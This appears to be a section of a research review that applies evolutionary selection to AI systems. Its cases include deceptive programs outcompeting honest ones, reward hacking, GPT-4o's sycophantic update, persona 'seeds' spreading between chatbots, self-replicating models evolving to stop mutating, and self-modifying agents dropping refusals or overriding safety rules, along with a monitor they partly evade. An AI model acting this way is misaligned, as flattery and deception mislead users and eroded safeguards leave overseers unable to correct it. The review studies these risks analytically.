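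Detection can reverse deception's advantage. If evaluators catch a deceptive program with probability $p$ and give its successors nothing, its expected fitness is $2.0(1-p)$. This is less than 1.5 when $p$ is more than 25%, so evaluators can make deception a losing strategy without catching most deceptive programs.

But they also need to catch enough of the more evasive kinds of deception, as with searches for unauthorised copies. Suppose they catch crude deception half the time and a subtler form one time in ten. Crude deceivers have an expected fitness of 1.0 and die out. Subtle ones have a fitness of 1.8, so if they start as one program in 1,000, they make up half of the population after about 38 generations. In the same way, farmers who removed the sprawling red plants ended up with upright green ones.

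### What the model leaves out

Capability and deception may not be independent. A more capable AI is probably better at misleading people, so selection for capability would increase deception even if evaluators didn't reward it at first. The two could also conflict. If the effort of deceiving people reduced a program's fitness from useful work from 1.5 to 0.9, its total fitness would be $0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4$, and honest programs, with a fitness of 1.5, would outcompete it. The conclusion that selection maximises both capability and deception depends on deception not reducing useful work in this way.

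McElroy reports that one mimic, the barnyard grass adapted to rice, has trouble living elsewhere because it copes less well with seasonal drought than the common form does. If evaluators often changed the conditions of a test, a program specialised in passing one version might similarly do worse on the others.

Harris lists many other omissions. For example, the programs do not communicate, form coalitions or adjust their designs to what people and other programs do. These omissions could make the forecast too gloomy or too hopeful. Deception would be less rewarding if programs earned computing power by exposing deceptive rivals, and more rewarding if they covered for one another.

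The evaluators in the deception model don't learn either, because the reward for a given trick is fixed. Suppose instead that they discover the trick after 12 generations, when 3% of programs use it, and from then on penalise it so heavily that deceptive programs have a fitness of 1.0. The ratio of deceptive to honest programs then falls by a third each generation and returns to its starting level in only about nine generations.

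Rice growers in India planted rice with purple leaves so that the green wild rice growing among it would stand out. Within 20 years the wild rice carried the gene for purple leaves too, according to *Interspecific Hybridization Is an Important Driving Force for Origin and Diversification*. Wild and cultivated rice can interbreed, so the wild rice could get the gene from the crop instead of evolving the colour from scratch. Harris's tree rules out this kind of transfer, because each program has only one parent. Real developers do borrow from one another, so a trick that worked for one system could reach unrelated systems much faster than through inheritance alone.

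Boudry doubts that deception affects which models spread, and cites the researcher Eric Drexler's view that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems that struggle to survive. But if a training procedure produces models that get higher ratings by misleading their evaluators, developers have a reason to reuse that procedure.

### Objective tests

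Harris provisionally suggests that people should allocate computing power by purely objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task. He argues that selection would then no longer favour deceiving people, because programs would gain nothing by misleading human evaluators. He accepts that programs could still exploit flaws in the measure, a practice researchers call reward hacking.

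Common barnyard grass is a major weed in the southern Mississippi valley, the main rice-growing region of the United States, but the form that mimics rice has never become widespread there. Kenneth Olsen, a biologist who worked on the genetic study, speculates that this is because American farmers rely on machines instead of weeding by hand, so looking like rice gives the weed little advantage. Fan's team has also asked whether barnyard grass elsewhere is now losing its resemblance to rice, and what part herbicides play.

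But weeds also get past methods that involve no human judgement. Common vetch, a weed in lentil fields, normally has round seeds, which are easy to separate from flat lentils. A form with flat seeds spread because the usual ways of cleaning the harvest could not remove it. Its seeds looked so much like lentils that followers of Trofim Lysenko, whose false theories of heredity dominated Soviet biology, claimed that lentils had turned into vetch. Breeding experiments showed that it was ordinary vetch, apparently differing in a single gene. *Population Genomic Approaches for Weed Science* gives another example, false flax, which came to match cultivated flax in appearance, ripening time and seed size.

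Herbicides involve even less human judgement, since a chemical either kills a plant or does not. Yet weeds have evolved resistance to the great majority of the ways herbicides work. McElroy argues that this is also a form of mimicry, because a resistant weed matches the crop in the only trait that the herbicide selects for.

As in the deception example, a program that earns an extra 0.5 from a flaw in an automated test grows from one in 1,000 of the population to half of it in 24 generations. The test may also select for behaviour that looks much like deception, as Charles Ofria's did with his digital organisms.

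The kind of flaw still matters, because a program that passes a coding test by exploiting a bug in the scoring software may have no ability to mislead people, whereas one that has evolved to win over human evaluators could use that ability on anyone. Developers can also fix a flaw in an automated test and rerun it on old programs, but they can't repair a weakness in human judgement so easily. Harris's suggestion is an improvement in this respect, provided that the test is truly independent of human opinion. McElroy expects that if robots learn to weed by sight, weeds may once again evolve to look like crops. Similarly, whatever misleads people could also mislead an automated evaluator trained to predict their ratings.

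Using a mixture of criteria would slow the spread of deception but not stop it. If human judgement decided only a fifth of the allocation, and misleading evaluators added 0.1 to a program's fitness instead of 0.5, deceptive programs would have a fitness of 1.6 against 1.5. They would take about 107 generations to reach half of the population instead of 24, which would give evaluators more time to notice and respond.

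The other difficulty is that an objective test covers only what someone has managed to define. If people selected programs solely for solving mathematical problems, the covariance in the Price equation implies that selection would affect honesty or kindness only to the extent that these were correlated with mathematical skill. No one has a formula for good advice or an appropriate tone, so companies that want chatbots to provide them must rely partly on what people say they like. People may like flattery, as many users of GPT-4o did.

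## A chatbot favoured for pleasing its users

OpenAI added the language model GPT-4o to its chatbot ChatGPT in May 2024 and updated it several times over the following year. One update in April 2025 made the model flatter people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days, although the users who tried it first had liked it. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with users or praises them despite the facts or against the users' own interests.

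### The April 2025 update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes such updates. The model writes answers to prompts, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data.

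Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In combination, the company believes, they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that user approval makes up a fraction $\lambda$ of the total reward, and that a flattering answer scores 0.6 more than a candid one on approval but 0.2 less on everything else. Training then favours flattery if

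$$0.6\lambda > 0.2(1-\lambda), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda > \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

If $\lambda$ starts at 0.18 and two changes each add 0.05, either change is harmless alone, but together they raise $\lambda$ to 0.28 and training starts to favour flattery.

OpenAI's automated tests of the new version generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the New York Times reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had also raised concerns about that spring's model and been overruled.

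OpenAI said that, besides complimenting people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One user complained in a post on the company's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, that it called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes even divine.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI saw that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company could reverse the change because it had kept the earlier version and controlled which one ChatGPT ran, whereas rice farmers could not undo the spread of a weed that looked like rice once its seed was in their fields.

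But the earlier version had problems too. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that company leaders were already getting puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. In the Wall Street Journal, *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* traces much of GPT-4o's popularity to an earlier use of feedback. ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on which ones they preferred. Versions with a lot of this training did not do much better on internal tests of science or reasoning. So the rollback removed the latest round of selection for approval but not the earlier ones.

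### Removal, protest and return

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Many users protested, and some grieved as if a friend or lover had died. Within days the company brought the model back for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) says some of these subscribers needed more time to move creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

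OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, this time permanently. Business, enterprise and education customers could still use it inside custom chatbots until 3 April. The company said that by January only 0.1% of users were choosing it on a given day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. That percentage understates how much people liked the model, because most users could no longer choose it.

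User demand clearly kept GPT-4o available for about six months longer, since OpenAI gives it as the reason for bringing the model back. It is harder to tell whether users' attachment to the model had the same effect. Some subscribers wanted it for their work, and their complaints might have been enough. OpenAI also retired GPT-4.1 and o4-mini on the same day in February, and it doesn't mention similar devotion to either, so GPT-4o's survival until that date isn't evidence of attachment. Better evidence would be the company's records of how many subscribers cancelled in August, what reasons they gave, and how it treated other models that people used as much but loved less.

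### What varied, what was inherited and what was favoured

The development of GPT-4o produced plenty of variation. OpenAI made five major updates to the model in its first year, each combining many smaller adjustments, and every round of training compared different answers to the same prompt.

Inheritance was looser, because a new version need not be a copy of the last one. OpenAI describes an update as starting from a pre-trained model and training it again. Much of what carries over is the method: the data, the reward signals and the weight given to each signal. Features can also carry over through the designers. OpenAI says that feedback from users who liked GPT-4o "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which got improvements to personality and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. When people notice a popular feature and build it again, that is inheritance in the weak sense that Lewontin's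 conditions allow.

However, a chatbot can be warm without flattering its users. According to Fortune, GPT-4o's remaining users complained that GPT-5.2 didn't connect with them in the same way, partly because OpenAI had added safeguards that discouraged the kind of relationship they had with the older model. So the company tried to keep the warmth and drop the flattery, though both were popular.

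Selection favoured winning users' approval at three levels, though not equally. During training, it acted on answers, making those that users preferred more likely. The company then selected among whole versions of the chatbot. In April 2025 it gave users' reactions more weight than its testers' views, and a few days later it reversed that priority.

The market selected among products. Training on user feedback had greatly increased ChatGPT's daily users, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Low (2025) reposted. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. He declared a "Code Orange", and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year, according to Slashdot's extract from the New York Times. People made all these decisions, so GPT-4o was domesticated throughout, but the company breeding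 it was under pressure from its customers.

### Do people prefer flattery?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Half got a chatbot that endorsed what they had done, and the rest got one that disapproved. After eight exchanges, those with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others did and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. But they also rated the quality of its answers 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

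In this experiment people approved more of the chatbot that helped them less, at least if making up was the better course. But the comparison was with a chatbot that took the other side, and people may simply dislike being told that they behaved badly. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Of 500 people who tried all three without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. In a separate three-week trial, people who talked to a flattering chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than those who talked to a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference was small, and the people with the flattering chatbot spent no less time with other people. Some users also say that ChatGPT's validation did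 them good, according to *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026).

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, got a different result with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided with no chatbot, an ordinary one, or one whose instructions made it more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, talking to it moved people away from their initial leaning on average, apparently because it also told them things they had not considered. The more sycophantic version did not push people further towards their leanings than having no chatbot. Participants found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and there was weaker evidence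 that they were less willing to use it again.

The topics may explain part of the disagreement, since someone hurt after a quarrel probably wants support more than someone choosing an investment does. People may also like flattery only up to a point. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had nearly 400 people discuss policy or get feedback on emails. Participants rated an assistant told to put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying than an ordinary one, but assistants told to flatter did no better than the ordinary one.

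Conlon and Schwardmann similarly suggest that current models may already offer close to the amount of validation that users like best. They compared 54 other models and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time. If this is right, selection by users makes blunt models more flattering and extreme flatterers less so. In Harris's model, deception rises to its highest reachable level because more of it always earns more computing power. Increasing flattery that people can notice seems to stop attracting users at a much lower level, though that level could still be higher than is good for them.

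### Personas that users spread as text

Chatbot personas can multiply, as can a model's weights. Adele Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, looked through hundreds of Reddit accounts, perhaps thousands, whose owners believed they had "awakened" a conscious persona in a chatbot, usually GPT-4o. These personas wrote at length about spirals, recursion and their own awareness. Their users posted the texts, and many also spread "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Others saved "spores", files that describe a particular persona so it can be restored later or moved to another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT after GPT-5 arrived, and about half worked.

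A seed meets the definition of a replicator, because people copy it and its wording affects how often they do. It spreads between unrelated users, as an infectious virus does, so its success does not depend on their wellbeing. Lopez thinks that most of the personas were parasitic, mainly because they reinforced false beliefs, but that some were harmless and that the effects ranged from preventing suicide to causing it. Lopez also thinks the pattern most likely arose without a plan, as parasites do in nature.

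The evidence is thin. Lopez collected the cases by hand from public posts, which over-represent personas whose users like to publicise them, and found few full transcripts that would show who introduced the theme. OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) reports an independent case that supports part of the account. ChatGPT told a Californian woman that she was 42,000 years old and had lived many lives. She insists she never asked for this, though she already believed in past lives.

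Lopez observes that the same themes seem to have arisen independently in most cases, which counts against the comparison with parasites. Some users were upset to find other people posting insights they had thought were theirs alone. If GPT-4o tended to produce this material for anyone with mystical interests, the personas resemble one another because they came from the same model, and few need to have descended from another persona's seed. Telling the difference would require tracing which seeds came from which and counting how often people reposted each version. *Persona Parasitology* points out that most talk of parasites has been descriptive, and asks what the idea predicts.

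A commenter on Lopez's post also objected that people who believe a conscious being needs their help have an ordinary reason to post its messages. Describing Christianity as a text that infects its hosts, by comparison, would miss why Christians share the Bible. Another commenter replied that the texts that spread best will contain claims of consciousness whether or not those claims are true. Both can be right, because people's beliefs make some texts spread better than others.

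### Submissiveness or an early divergence

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, sees sycophancy as a sign that AI is not heading towards domination. Like Boudry and Friederich, he contrasts AI with animals that evolved in the wild, adding that a language model does not have to find its own electricity as an animal has to find food. He concludes that selection makes AI submissive or sycophantic, the opposite of selfish, because people keep the models that satisfy them. He concedes that sycophancy creates another danger, because chatbots can reinforce people's delusions, and cites cases of psychosis and suicide.

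GPT-4o fits this account fairly well, but Heylighen treats helping users achieve their goals as nearly the same thing as satisfying their preferences. The April update satisfied the users who tested it but, in OpenAI's judgement, served them badly.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks of their human evaluators, so that answers look better without being better. On this view, flattery is an early and mild divergence from human interests. A more capable system with the same habit might conceal its mistakes to win approval, which would not be submissive behaviour.

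When someone asks for candour, a submissive model should comply, while one that pursues approval should go on flattering as long as flattery gets better ratings. Naveed and Fain's benchmark tests favour the first reading, which is Heylighen's. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the ordinary model was accurate 59.6% of the time, compared with 81.9% for the same model instructed to put accuracy first. But people found the instructed version less respectful and less satisfying, so a company that trained its models on such ratings would be selecting against candour that it could have had by asking for it.

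## Language models that evolve in the laboratory

Staff at OpenAI decided which features of GPT-4o its successors would keep. Hintze removed people from that step by building language models that produce their own offspring, to find out what a line of such models keeps and loses. Most of these models are tiny, with about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights).

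### A model that writes its successor's program

The models run inside a sealed-off program called the box. Each model passes on a single text, its genome, which the box uses twice in every generation:

1. The box runs the genome as a program. The program builds a new language model and trains it to reproduce a text, and that text is the genome itself.
2. The box prompts the trained model with the phrase "Let there be life!" and records what it writes. This output is the genome of an offspring.

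A language model picks each character at random, using probabilities it learned in training, so it sometimes picks a wrong one. These errors are the mutations. The box treats every model alike and never corrects a genome. It also blocks access to the internet and to other models' files, which protects the computer and stops a model from copying its parent's weights.

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the first genome, which was 1,791 characters long. In each of three generations, 14 or 15 of the 20 offspring were exact copies. None of the others could reproduce, because almost any change to ordinary code breaks it. Some mutants survived when Hintze added text that the program ignores. In one, "ever" had become "evs.", and all 20 of its offspring inherited the mistake.

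### Selection for accurate copying

To test selection, Hintze started a population of 100 from a deliberately poor copier. Only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. Its genome included 48 short lines that set features such as the model's size and how fast it learned, so a mutation could change these features slightly without breaking the program. Every model had the same amount of computation, and whatever it did not use for its own training went into producing offspring. The next generation was 100 models drawn at random from all the offspring.

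After 16 generations, exact copies made up 92% of a working model's offspring on average. The population had nearly gone extinct, with only 7 to 12 working models in each of generations 1 to 3. All 88 working models in the last generation had inherited the same two mutations, one that made the model larger and one that made it learn faster. Accurate copiers left more offspring that could reproduce, even though the box did not reward accuracy directly.

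In an earlier experiment, Hintze had chosen parents purely by how fast they replicated. A mutant appeared that barely trained its model. It was chosen as the parent in 99 of the 100 draws in generation 17, but none of its offspring could replicate, and the population died out in generation 18. If fitness counts only copies that can be copied in turn, this mutant had a fitness of zero. The selection rule used speed as a proxy for fitness and put no limit on the reward for it. With the fixed budget, a mutant that used none of it for training could have had at most 40 offspring to the original's 24, so it could not have displaced all the others in one generation.

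### What selection kept and what decayed

Hintze next followed three single lines of descent. At each step, a few offspring competed and one replaced the parent, even if all of them were worse than it. Each line carried some extra content in its genome.

One line carried a controller, a string of 64 letters that steers an agent in a simple game. The agent has to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones, and because it has a blind spot, it must remember what it saw a moment earlier. At the start it handled 47.5% of the trials correctly, about as many as a random controller would. Hintze selected only for this score. Within 8 steps the line had beaten the best possible controller without memory (77.5%), and at step 107 it handled every trial correctly. It improved this quickly because its genome, by design, introduced about four letter errors into the controller per offspring, while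 the rest of the genome stayed mostly unchanged.

Another line carried an abridged short story, Ambrose Bierce's *Moxon's Master*, which the program never used. By step 300 the story had lost its title, "answer" had become "answe", and two deletions had shortened the text from 2,141 characters to 1,282. Selection probably helped shorten it, because this line was selected for using less compute to copy itself, and a shorter story takes less compute to copy. The RNA in Spiegelman's test tubes lost its unused genes for a similar reason. The line cut its compute per copy more than 20,000-fold. In the process it lost its attention layer, the part that lets a language model relate one piece of text to another, because a model can memorise a fixed text without it.

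The last lineage carried 100 facts in the form of questions and answers, and its first model could answer all of them. There was no selection for correct answers. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts had mutated, mostly in the question. One about Wimbledon now began "Sporo played". The model could still answer 84 of the questions.

Even the copying machinery decayed where selection did not maintain it. In the game-playing line, where the resources used for copying did not affect selection, a mutation at step 2 roughly doubled them. After another mutation at step 97, the line could no longer write three of the twelve letters that controllers use.

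### A human-given goal that no longer affects copying

Suppose that one of those 100 lines of text had been an instruction to look after people, and that following it made no difference to how often a model was copied. If the lines continued to mutate at the same rate, half of them would have changed after $t$ steps, where

$$0.74^{t/300} = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = 300 \times \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1/0.74)} \approx 690.$$

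This estimate extrapolates to more than twice the length of the experiment and rests on a single lineage. Even if the 100 facts mutated independently, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 480 to 1,000 steps. A line can also change without the model losing the answer. The model lost 16 answers in 300 steps, and at that rate it would take about 1,190 steps to lose half.

An AI lineage that put off helping people until it had finished growing would be exposed to this drift while it waited. Random errors could stop its goal from influencing what it does, while selection preserved whatever still helped it get copied. The errors would be very unlikely to make it selfish in the ordinary sense by turning that goal into a wish to multiply. People could counter the drift by deleting the copies that neglected them. A lineage with a damaged goal would then lose copies, as lineages with damaged controllers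 did in the game.

### Populations that stopped mutating

Hintze also tried models that inherit their parent's weights directly. Each model wrote a program that copied the model's weights and changed a few at random. The program also contained a controller for the same game, which determined how many offspring the model had. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The working models' average success rate rose from 50% of trials to only 57–60%. Harmful mutations built up faster than selection removed them, and most populations died out at the highest mutation rate.

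Twelve populations at that rate survived because they stopped mutating. Each population independently evolved models that wrote a program in which the instruction to change the weights no longer worked, so every child was an exact copy of its parent.

A model that copies itself exactly has an advantage because none of its children are broken. If a tenth of a mutating model's children are broken and the two kinds are otherwise equal, exact copiers gain on mutating models by a factor of $1/0.9 \approx 1.11$ per generation. They then grow from 1% of the population to half in about 44 generations. The mutating models can keep up only if useful mutations raise their fitness by about 11% per generation, which is a lot. Hintze tried to stop exact copiers from taking over by giving a fitness of zero to any child identical to its parent, but all 80 populations under that rule died out.

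Organisms cannot reduce their mutation rate to zero, but computers normally copy files exactly. Hintze concludes that evolution in such replicators may limit itself. If so, any goal that is in the weights when mutation stops will stay there. Later copies would keep the model's concern for people, if it had any, as well as any hidden faults.

Exact copying is only a brake on evolution, though, because a line that never changes can lose to one that somebody improves on purpose.

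### A real model that teaches its offspring

The tiny models had learned little beyond their own genomes, so Hintze also used Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small general-purpose language model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on about 36 trillion tokens of text. Hintze first trained it to write a suitable genome. When the box ran this genome, the parent generated a large amount of text, and a new model, starting from random weights, learned to predict what the parent would write next.

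Teaching one child with 2 billion tokens took about two days and $100 to $200 on a rented data-centre chip, or three days on a consumer graphics card. The child could copy the genome almost perfectly but was much less capable than its parent. On seven standard tests, its lead over random guessing was about a third of the parent's. If the parent scored 55% on a test with four choices per question, a child like this would score about 35%.

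The child model was more likely to keep facts that its parent predicted with high confidence, and it differed most from its parent on kinds of text that the parent seldom generates without a prompt. Hintze estimates that even 100 billion tokens would not close the gap. One curve fitted to the results levels off at 41% of the parent's lead, but a straight line fits them equally well, so the limit is uncertain.

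Hintze measured only one generation but expects each further generation to lose more. If every generation kept a third of its parents' lead, the grandchildren would have a ninth of the original lead and the great-grandchildren about 4%. Teaching a population of 100 children with 10 billion tokens each would take one consumer graphics card about four and a half years.

Whether values would survive this kind of copying depends on where the model stores them. A rule written into the genome would be inherited almost intact, but a general disposition, such as tact, would presumably be inherited only to the extent that it affected the text the parent produced.

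That effect can be hard to see. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes experiments in which a "teacher" model told to love cats continues sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers can come to love cats too. This happens most consistently when teacher and student derive from the same model, whereas Hintze's child started from random weights. A system may therefore pass on its values more reliably by retraining a copy of itself than by teaching a new model from scratch.

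### From tiny models to large ones

Single lines of descent are useful evidence about drift in larger populations, because the expected rate of neutral change doesn't depend on population size. Suppose that a mutation which makes no difference to copying occurs with probability $\mu$ per individual per generation. A population of $N$ then produces an average of $N\mu$ such mutations per generation, and each has a $1/N$ chance of eventually spreading to the whole population. The expected rate of change is therefore $N\mu \times 1/N = \mu$, the same as in a single line. Population size does matter for useful and harmful mutations, so single lines are a poorer guide to how fast a population would adapt.

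The speed of drift depends on how accurately a system copies, so it does not carry over to large systems. Large systems could also keep backups and compare copies against them. A capable model that read "Sporo played at Wimbledon?" would recognize the original question, so small errors in a written goal might be harmless.

The bigger gap is between what Hintze's large and small models could do. The smallest model that wrote a working genome had 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many as the model Hintze could feasibly copy by teaching. Hintze thinks a large model would more plausibly copy its own weights and then retrain the copy on a body of text that it also inherits and changes. Hintze did not test this, and calls it self-modification rather than Darwinian evolution.

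Large models have begun to modify their own weights. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, had a 27-billion-parameter model write programs that changed its weights over five generations. In each generation, they kept the best change if it improved accuracy on a hidden set of maths problems. Accuracy on a separate set rose from 76.30% to 77.75%. The model in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) restored a damaged copy of itself to over 80% of its original accuracy on unseen image tasks.

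The repair suggests that a lineage could undo some of its own copying errors. But the model had its graded answers to guide it, and repairing a damaged value would require someone to grade that value. Similarly, a change that improved the model's maths but weakened its honesty would still pass a test of accuracy in maths.

### Agents that learn from their own record

Most agents that change themselves today revise their memory, tools or written instructions rather than their weights. Experiments on these agents rarely involve copying or competition between agents, but they are relevant to the Price equation's term for imperfect copying, because they show whether an agent's next version differs from the last in a consistent direction.

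In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to use a coding tool for maths problems. They then gave it easy problems that it could solve without the tool, and included its past choices and rewards in each new prompt. After five rounds, it used the tool on 17.2% of hard problems, down from 57.3%, and its accuracy on them fell from 59.2% to 45.2%.

Han and colleagues describe the general process as a shift towards self-interested strategies, but this change lowered the agent's score on hard problems. Using the tool subtracted an extra 0.5 units, and a correct answer to a hard problem added 5. The agent therefore saved about 0.2 units per hard problem by using the tool less, but lost about 0.7 by getting fewer answers right. The change looks more like a bad habit picked up on easy problems, and using a tool is hardly a moral value.

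In their experiment on collusion, which is closer to the question, eight agents decided in each round whether to collude. Colluders gained 20% if enough others joined in and lost 20% if too few did. When four colluders were enough, one kind of training against collusion initially reduced it from 76.8% to 35.7%, but collusion rose again as the agents saw it succeed. When at least six were needed, early failures drove collusion down, often to nearly zero. The agents' experience could thus weaken or reinforce the effect of their training.

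Training held up better in a bargaining game where some agents had to raise a value and others had to lower it. Trained agents seldom departed from their roles in any of the six rounds, while untrained agents did so increasingly often. In all these experiments the weights stayed fixed after training, so deleting the record of past rounds would restore the original behaviour.

Larger models can change too. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent with 480 billion parameters fix software for three rounds and write notes on what worked. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With its notes in the prompt, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, although nobody had tried to corrupt it. Notes about how to get tasks done probably work against refusal directly. Drift is a less likely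 explanation. Fixing software gives an agent no reason to practise refusing, but random errors would be unlikely to remove 45 percentage points in three rounds.

Shao and colleagues also tested models that retrain their own weights on problems they set themselves. The models' safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. Because this change is in the weights, deleting a file of notes would not reverse it.

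### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) argues that safety must decay in any closed society of agents that modify themselves, and supports this with conversations from an online community of AI agents. "Must" is too strong, because agents that are free to change their values do not always lose them.

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models tools to write and revise their own system prompts, starting from an empty one. Over 54 runs, all six kept returning to honesty, clarity and curiosity. These values lasted through more than 100 revisions in the longest run, by GPT-4o, although about 30% of the words were typically new in each revision.

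This is probably because the same trained model wrote every version. If a value dropped out of one prompt, the model's weights could supply it again in the next. Hintze's 100 facts could not be restored this way, because each new model learned only from its parent's text.

Stroganov mainly measured the content of the prompts, which may differ from how the models behaved. GPT-4o's behaviour may not have changed much either, since a blind comparison of its answers before and after 20 revisions found no reliable difference. But when Stroganov asked GPT-4o to make itself happier, it had stopped describing itself as an AI by the tenth revision. The two Claude models were more like Hintze's frozen populations, because they stopped revising on their own in all 18 of their runs, usually after a few versions.

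Values that people supply in writing may be less durable than trained ones. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, gave coding agents short statements of values, such as a preference for bold changes or for cautious ones. On a programming contest problem, the bold agents had the highest average score and the cautious agents the lowest, a difference of 60,383 points. When the agents could edit their values during 15 sessions of work, the difference shrank to 20,391 points. Most of the edited statements grew longer and became highly specific to the task. The cautious agents scored better as a result. Losing a given value can therefore improve an agent's work, which is a reason to expect agents to lose values this way.

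Liang and colleagues did not let the agents edit their safety rules, and the software restored those rules before every session. This protects the text from drift, just as exact copying protects weights, but an agent can still stop following a rule whose wording hasn't changed.

In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) studied personal assistants that revise their own instructions, memory or tools. Assistants wrote themselves rules about what to "always" do, and these new rules often took priority over earlier safety notices. One assistant built a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default.

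The assistants that changed themselves completed 47.2% of the test tasks, compared with 35.7% for otherwise identical assistants that could not. They also failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the unchanged assistants failed none. These counts exaggerate the difference, because Das and colleagues had searched for tests that the unchanged assistant would pass and the changed one would fail. Across all the tests they tried during the search, the changed assistants failed 32% and the unchanged ones failed 24%.

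Das and colleagues then built a monitor that reads an assistant's reasoning before the assistant acts. With one of the models, the monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of harmful outputs when the fault lay in the assistant's instructions or memory, but only 55% when it lay in a tool the assistant had made, because the reasoning could look harmless until the tool ran.
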